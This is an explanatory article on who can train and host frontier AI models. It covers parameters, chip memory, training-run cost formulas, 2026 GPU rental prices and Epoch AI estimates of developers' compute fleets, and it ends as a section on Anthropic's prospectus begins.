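# Who can train and host frontier AI models, and what hosting costs at each scale

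## Training a model and hosting a model are different jobs

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A developer trains a model by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions are good. Hosting, also called serving or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for training once per model, while the host pays for computing every time someone sends a request.

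Training and hosting use the same kinds of chip, but in very different quantities. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, and few organisations can assemble that many. A finished model might run on eight chips or, if it is small, on the graphics card in a gaming computer. So an organisation that cannot train a leading model may still be able to host one, if it can get the model file.

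### Tokens, weights and training

Models process text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. A model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers. To produce one token, the computer multiplies and adds using these weights to find a likely next token, appends it to the text and starts again. The cost of producing an answer therefore rises almost in proportion to its length.

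Training sets the values of a model's weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the computer has the model predict each next token in a text, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes that change, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants in this second stage, as Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

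Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the cluster of chips used to train it. Copying the file costs almost nothing.

The final training run, which produces the released model, happens only once, but it follows a long period of smaller experiments, synthetic data generation and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent most of their research computing budget on work other than final runs. Training and hosting also overlap, since reinforcement learning requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts, which is the same work as hosting.

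### Total and active parameters

In the simplest design, every token passes through every weight. Many of the largest models instead use mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) mathematically analyzes the standard sparse version, in which a router scores the experts for each input, selects the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. According to the paper, this design lets a developer increase the total number of parameters while keeping the computation for each input under control.

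Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a large example. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active, meaning they take part in producing any one token. The router picks 16 of the 896 experts, or under 2%, but nearly 4% of the parameters are active because every token also uses certain other parts of the network, such as two shared experts and the layers that relate each token to the text before it.

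Total parameters determine how much memory a host needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes. The next token may need a different 16 experts, so the computer must keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory it can read quickly, even though it uses only a small share of them for each token.

### Chips, and how many each job takes

A computer can do most of the arithmetic in a language model in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that AI chips, which include graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, do this far better than ordinary processors. They also carry a limited amount of very fast memory beside the processor. In hosting, this memory matters as much as the arithmetic, because the chip has to fetch the active weights again for each round of tokens. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of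 this memory, and the newer B300 has 288.

Analysts compare mixed fleets of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The research institute Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore counts one million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as 2.3 million H100e. Because the unit covers only peak arithmetic, two fleets with the same H100e can differ a good deal in memory, and so in the size of model that each chip or server can hold.

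One arithmetic operation is a FLOP. Researchers state the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, which makes it possible to work out how much hardware a run ties up. Denain and Wu use this relation:

chip-seconds = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second needs about 4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 52,000 chips working for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about five times as many operations.

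Producing one token of an answer takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. For Kimi K3, that makes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and 2 × 10¹⁴ for a 1,000-token answer, or about a fifth of a second on one H100 at peak speed. The 10²⁶ operations of the training run would be enough for some 480 billion such answers. Real servers run well below peak speed, and long conversations add work that this estimate leaves out, but an answer still takes only a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

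Training also requires more coordination among chips than hosting does. In training, thousands of chips work on one set of weights and must combine their corrections before moving on to the next batch of text, so the developer needs them in one place, or in a few places with extremely fast links. Requests from different users are independent, so a host can run one copy of the model in Ohio and another in Frankfurt, and add a third when demand grows.

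That last possibility is why hosting can rival training in size. One copy is small, but a service with hundreds of millions of users needs many copies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in October 2025, cited an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference. Hosting and training then compete for the same chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and said that tying up around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

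### Two meanings of "frontier"

People use "frontier" for the most capable models and also for the developers with the most computing power. The two groups overlap but aren't the same, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion about who is "at the frontier".

Epoch AI believes that five American developers had the most computing power available in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX). These are estimates, since developers rarely disclose their chips, and the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. Epoch AI adds in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five are "not necessarily the leaders in model quality". Meta, for example, was then spending heavily to catch up.

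Capability depends on more than the size of the training run. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's estimate in the Transformer article. A more capable model can also have a worse pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as summarized in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on an index that combines many capability tests (149 against 137). This is because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

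Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a model from the year before. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). So the figure is good evidence that a run below 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a leading model, but weak evidence about how much compute the year's best model required.

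Some developers with far fewer chips also count as frontier developers if the test is capability, above all the leading Chinese laboratories. In Moonshot AI's July 2026 comparison, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 71.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools and trailed both Fable 5 at 53.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the best downloadable models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

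For someone choosing a model to host, the useful definition of a frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time, regardless of how many operations were used to train it.

### What a host needs

Hosting a model requires its weights, enough memory to hold them, and enough users to keep the hardware busy. An organization can have any two of these without the third.

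A company can host a model only if the developer gives it access to the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share the weights of their leading models only with cloud companies that serve the models under contract, as Microsoft and Amazon do for OpenAI's. Everyone else can send requests to these models but can't host them, whatever hardware they own. Users can download, run and customise open-weight models, as Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* explains, but the licence may set conditions. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under its own licence, and the cloud provider Hyperstack advises customers to read it before they build a commercial service on the model.

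Memory limits which machines can host a model. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3 with quantised weights, meaning they are stored in fewer bits to save space, in this case about four bits each. At half a byte per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1.4 terabytes, and Hyperstack measured the actual download at 1.56 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes each have about 1.5 terabytes between them. Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud company, calls this setup unrealistic for Kimi K3 because the weights alone would fill the machine, leaving no space for the record of each conversation that a model needs while it generates. Eight B300 chips would have room, and Dell lists one of its B300 servers as compatible. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more chips in one tightly linked group, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

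A model can be run for only a few users, but each token is then expensive, because a server costs nearly the same whether it is answering one person or hundreds. Hosts lower the cost per token by batching, which means processing many people's requests together. Yotta Labs concludes that a cluster for Kimi K3 pays off only at sustained high volume, and suggests that most teams buy access to the largest models by the request and host smaller ones themselves. The company sells computing, so it has no obvious reason to discourage customers from renting a cluster.

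Hosts fall into a few sizes based on memory and demand. The capacities below assume the same bytes per parameter as the Kimi K3 download and count only the weights, so the practical limits are lower.

| Host | Typical memory for weights | Largest model whose weights fit |
|---|---|---|
| One consumer graphics card | 8 to 32 gigabytes | About 14 to 57 billion parameters |
| Home server: several cards, or a desktop computer with a large shared memory | 64 to 512 gigabytes | About 100 to 900 billion |
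| Eight-chip server | 640 gigabytes (H100) to 2.3 terabytes (B300) | About 1 to 4 trillion |
| 72-chip rack, wired to work as one machine | 13 to 20 terabytes | More than 20 trillion |
| Cloud fleet | Many racks in many data centres | Any current model, in many copies |

A household will rarely keep even one graphics card busy, though that may not matter to it. A company with a few hundred employees might keep an eight-chip server busy during office hours and leave it idle at night. A rack or a fleet makes sense for hosts that receive requests from thousands or millions of people. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s.

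## What a frontier training run costs

Four numbers determine most of the cost of a final training run: how many operations it takes, how fast the chips are, what share of that speed they achieve, and what a chip costs per hour. Denain and Wu convert the chip time from seconds to hours and multiply it by a rental price:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

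Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. About two are for predicting the token, as in hosting, and about four are for working out the corrections to the weights. A model with 400 billion active parameters that trains on 42 trillion tokens needs 6 × 400 billion × 42 trillion operations, or about 10²⁶.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips. In theory, doubling the number of chips halves the time and leaves the cost unchanged.

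Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers, and 40% is above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume. Their range is low partly because the Chinese developers they studied use the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. The same run costs about $220 million at 25% utilisation and $370 million at 15%. Analysts who agree about a model can therefore publish cost estimates that differ by more than a factor of two because they assume different utilisation.

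Chips run faster when they work with shorter numbers, so training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic can save money if the model's quality holds up. Denain and Wu put the H800's speed at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits and 0.99 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits, a difference that would cut the cost by about a third. Only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, trained at 8 bits.

### The same run at 2026 prices

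The $2 price was realistic in January 2026, but chip rents have risen since. The H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (ixbt.com, 2026). The newer B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A developer renting tens of thousands of chips would probably pay closer to the transaction price.

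Here is the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at these prices, assuming 40% utilisation throughout. The B200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Chip and date (2026) | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, January | $2.00 | 69 million | $140 million | 32,000 |
| H100, mid-October, transactions | $2.74 | 69 million | $190 million | 32,000 |
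| H100, mid-October, advertised | $3.53 | 69 million | $245 million | 32,000 |
| B200, August | about $5.65 | 31 million | $175 million | 14,000 |

The B200 costs about twice as much per hour as the H100 but does more than twice the arithmetic, so the total cost is slightly lower and the developer needs fewer than half as many chips.

The B200 figure may already be out of date. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and ixbt.com's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) both reported that B200 rents had more than doubled since January, citing another price tracker, Ornn Data. The two articles give different rises for the H100, 35% and 54%, from the same data. The lower figure fits the move from $2 to $2.74. On October 1 the cloud company Nebius also raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS)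 Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, and in the first quarter of 2026 rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January prices. They then recovered, starting in April and May. The recovery coincided with a large increase in token use, so demand for hosting may have raised the price of training. The rental data can't show how much of the rise came from hosting and how much from shortages of chips, data centers or electricity.

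Most of the largest developers own some of their chips or hold them under long contracts, so they don't pay the hourly market price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the cost to an owner by spreading the purchase price of the hardware over its working life, adding electricity, and charging each training run for the share it used. Estimates based on cloud rents were about twice as high on average. At that ratio, the run that costs $140 million to rent would cost an owner around $70 million. But an owner that uses its chips for training also gives up what it could have earned by renting them out or serving customers, and the 2026 price rises increased that lost income.

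### Why the chips need fast links

The formula doesn't account for where the chips are, and a developer can't get the same result from 32,000 chips scattered around the world as from 32,000 in one place. A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so a group of chips splits the model and exchanges intermediate results while processing each piece of text. The developer runs many groups in parallel on different text, and the groups must average their corrections to the weights at the end of every step. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 2 terabytes, and a run repeats this exchange many thousands of times.

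A chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic, but the developer still pays for it. If a step takes 10 seconds of calculation and 2.5 seconds of waiting, the waiting adds 25% to the bill. The other groups of chips also have to wait for the slowest one, and a single broken chip can stop the run until the software replaces it and reloads a recent copy of the weights. Fast links are expensive, but they recover their cost by keeping the chips busier. Cottier and colleagues add 23% to the hardware cost to account for the network that connects a cluster.

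### What pretraining and reinforcement learning each add

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning). Developers then found ways to benefit from much more reinforcement learning, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

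Post-training had been so small that tripling it added little cost. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-4.5 is assumed to have cost about $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance for about a tenth of the cost. These are round numbers based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark. The $200 million may be low, since Epoch AI suggests in a note that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, at around $500 million.

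This change explains why GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI doesn't give a number of operations for either. Applying the same amount of post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more high-quality training tasks and more time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model and released it in August 2025.

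Reinforcement learning can raise a model's capability scores even when pretraining loss stays about the same. According to ITHome, GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different text and that the index scores came from different test settings. Comparisons between models from the same company are therefore more reliable.

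Pretraining still matters because it sets the starting point for reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation than pretraining because generating attempts, like hosting, leaves chips idle while weights load from memory. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If a fifth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run goes to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest to pretraining at 40%, each stage takes about 56 million H100-hours. The whole run then costs about $300 million at October's transaction price, compared with $190 million if it were all pretraining.

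Gains from reinforcement learning could not stay cheap for long at the original pace of scaling. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning soon takes up most of the training budget, and tripling it nearly triples the total cost. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that training runs would start growing again for this reason, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

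### The final run is the smaller part of the bill

Developers use most of their research computing on work that comes before the final run. They try out new designs and training methods on small models, then repeat the promising ones at larger sizes. Ten experiments at a tenth of the final scale cost about as much as the final run.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs for released models took 9.6% of it. Press reports gave $3 billion for computing to train models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", which seems to be one year's share of a larger purchase. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading this purchase over two years, so it counted the purchase as $2 billion, which brings the total to $5 billion. If the period were four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs would fall to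 about 7%.

Denain and Wu used two much smaller companies to check whether this was typical. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Both companies had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the operations in each final run and price them with the formula above. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's training months before its release. They ran the calculation 50,000 times, varying utilisation and the rental price, which they took to be between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour.

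| Developer | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. That calculation removes the Hailuo models' final runs but not the experiments behind them, so the true share for the remaining models is probably somewhat higher. Z.ai's disclosed spending mostly covers fees to outside computing suppliers and leaves out hardware it owns, so its real share is probably a little lower than 12.3%.

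These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments waste more chip time when jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them, and chips sit idle between them. The percentages also come from only three companies, and Denain and Wu hoped for more evidence from the share prospectuses of larger developers, including Anthropic.

The pattern is still fairly convincing because it appears in companies of very different sizes in two countries. It also means the cost of a final run can be a misleading guide to a model's total development cost. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably had a cheaper final run than GPT-4.5 but cost more overall, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The very low training costs reported for some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's,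 are also usually for final runs alone.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the full cost of developing four older models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Hardware made up 47% to 67%, and electricity only 2% to 6%. Even when electricity is cheap, it can be hard to get enough of it. Training Gemini Ultra required an estimated 35 megawatts.

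### The billion-dollar forecast

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They based this on 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and they counted hardware and electricity rather than the price of renting computers. If the trend continued, they wrote, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

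Training compute grew faster than cost because chips kept delivering more operations per dollar. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI data showing that training compute for frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. Among models trained since 2018, the number of chips used has grown 1.7 times a year, training time 1.5 times and chip speed 1.4 times.

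Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the latest models cost as much as $100 million and that the figure could reach $100 billion within a few years, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. If costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, that thousandfold increase would take almost eight years.

The public evidence so far fits the slower forecast better. Epoch AI put Grok 4, the largest known run, at about $500 million in 2025. Repeating its roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations on rented H100s at October 2026 prices would cost about $950 million. A cost of $500 million in mid-2025, growing 2.4 times a year, would have passed $1 billion by mid-2026. No public estimate puts a run at that cost, but developers rarely publish their training compute, so one could easily have happened without outsiders knowing.

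OpenAI could have spent a billion dollars on a training run earlier. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. That would have cost $1.4 billion at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, but OpenAI found a cheaper way to make a better model.

The main problem with using the cost trend to decide who can compete is that Cottier and colleagues selected models by training compute, and the models that used the most aren't always the most capable. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times the compute of GPT-4. Over the same period, the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year.

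GPT-4 reportedly took around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days to train, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. That is about 57 million A100-hours. An H100 does roughly three times as much work per hour, so the same run would take about 19 million H100-hours, or $52 million at October 2026 prices. The cost of the largest runs may well reach a billion dollars on schedule, but developers have not needed to match that growth to build a leading model.

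### Claude models under 10²⁶ operations

The strongest evidence for that is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan adds that many took considerably fewer. backslashN reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million if nearly all of it was pretraining, and $300 million or more if a substantial part was reinforcement learning. These estimates use H100 rental prices, so Anthropic's actual costs could be quite different.

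Willison (2025) relayed a message from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million would buy 15 million hours, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models could use several times as much training compute as 3.7 Sonnet and still stay under 10²⁶ operations.

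McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges he can't see their data. The disclosure also affects regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for deciding which models to regulate. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, partly because the higher threshold could miss capable models. At October prices, a pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million.

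The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that training Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 might have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and guessed that a larger Anthropic model planned for 2027 might take 1.5 × 10²⁷. The larger model would cost nearly $3 billion to train on rented H100s at October prices, well above the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues forecast for that year. Nesov based both estimates on hardware, pricing and published loss curves, and Anthropic has confirmed neither.

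### The same capability gets cheaper every year

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls quickly because researchers keep reducing the operations required by improving the network's design, selecting better training text, and finding more effective methods of reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as many operations to reach the same capability a year later.

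If that rate holds, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. At a constant H100 price of $2.74, the pretraining cost would fall from $190 million to $32 million and then to about $5 million. The actual saving varies with the task, and chip prices can reduce it for a while, as the rise in rents shows.

Leading developers mostly use these savings to train better models rather than cheaper ones. A developer that uses five times as much compute as last year, with methods six times as efficient, gets the equivalent of a thirtyfold increase in compute. Finding more efficient methods also takes experiments, which account for most of the research budget. A developer can therefore need billions of dollars to find the methods that keep the cost of its final training run modest.

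OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, and the data suggest that progress in pretraining sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, so OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

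Loss figures can't separate better methods from larger runs, and OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. The code sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of the measurement. Radar Digital adds that measured progress in what the models can do didn't speed up by a similar amount. If better methods explain much of the change, the cost of reaching any given level could fall faster than sixfold a year. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which he thinks could speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger.

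## Which organisations have the computing power to train at the frontier

A final training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million on H100s rented at October 2026 prices, which many large companies could afford. But if a developer uses about a tenth of its research computing for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, training one such model a year would take a research computing budget of about $1.9 billion, enough to rent roughly 80,000 H100s for the year.

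Only some of the companies that own the most AI chips also use the most for leading models. Amazon and Microsoft rent out much of their enormous fleets, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

### Who owns the chips

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. It tracks purchases of chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and cautions that its data miss some owners.

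Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Roughly three quarters of that was its own TPUs and the rest was Nvidia chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e.

The world total of about 20 million H100e counts chips sold, including some that had not yet been installed. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

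### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of the five developers that have the most. The estimates cover research, training and inference in December 2025, and each is a range that Epoch AI gives a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
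| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own data centers in Memphis |

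These fleets are far larger than a single training run needs. A run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so in theory OpenAI could have done more than 50 at once and SpaceXAI 19. In practice, OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and most of the rest for experiments. The extra chips let a developer test many more ideas and keep serving customers during a large training run.

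The estimates are a year old, and the fleets have grown a lot since. OpenAI's grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI and about 1.4 for Anthropic a year earlier.

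### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over time, and it gave the figures in units of electrical power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into a number of chips. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment. A chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems uses about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much computation. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would therefore equal 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200.

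Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a delay for installation. It also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figure includes cooling and other building power, which would mean fewer chips.

A second method starts from money:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI used that total to estimate the spending rate at the end of the year, which implies 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the power-based figure. The gap is larger for 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

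The Anthropic estimate is weaker because the power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's computing power, so Epoch AI used a wider range. The power figure also doesn't fit well with reported spending. In the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's total. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google.

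Anthropic's share prospectus has since confirmed the rough size of the bill, putting 2025 spending on computing at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi probably added 200,000. Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips and TPUs.

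For Google and Meta, Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips the parent company owns but has to guess how many the AI laboratory gets. Google's chief financial officer said about half of the company's machine learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Google probably had 3.4 million H100e running, so DeepMind's models would have used 1.58 million of them.

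Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its social networks. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's chips (between a third and four fifths) went to its AI lab, and calls this assumption "vibe-sy". Epoch AI's range for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because most of SpaceXAI's chips were in two data centers that Epoch AI has studied closely.

The estimates also depend on who is credited with the computing used when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI counts it toward Anthropic's total, since Anthropic pays for the chips, but not toward OpenAI's, since Microsoft paid for them. Including Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. The estimates are precise enough to show that each of the five had more than half a million H100e, but not whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more.

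### What renting costs: Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended it twice in November. It is the most detailed account so far of how a leading developer pays for computing.

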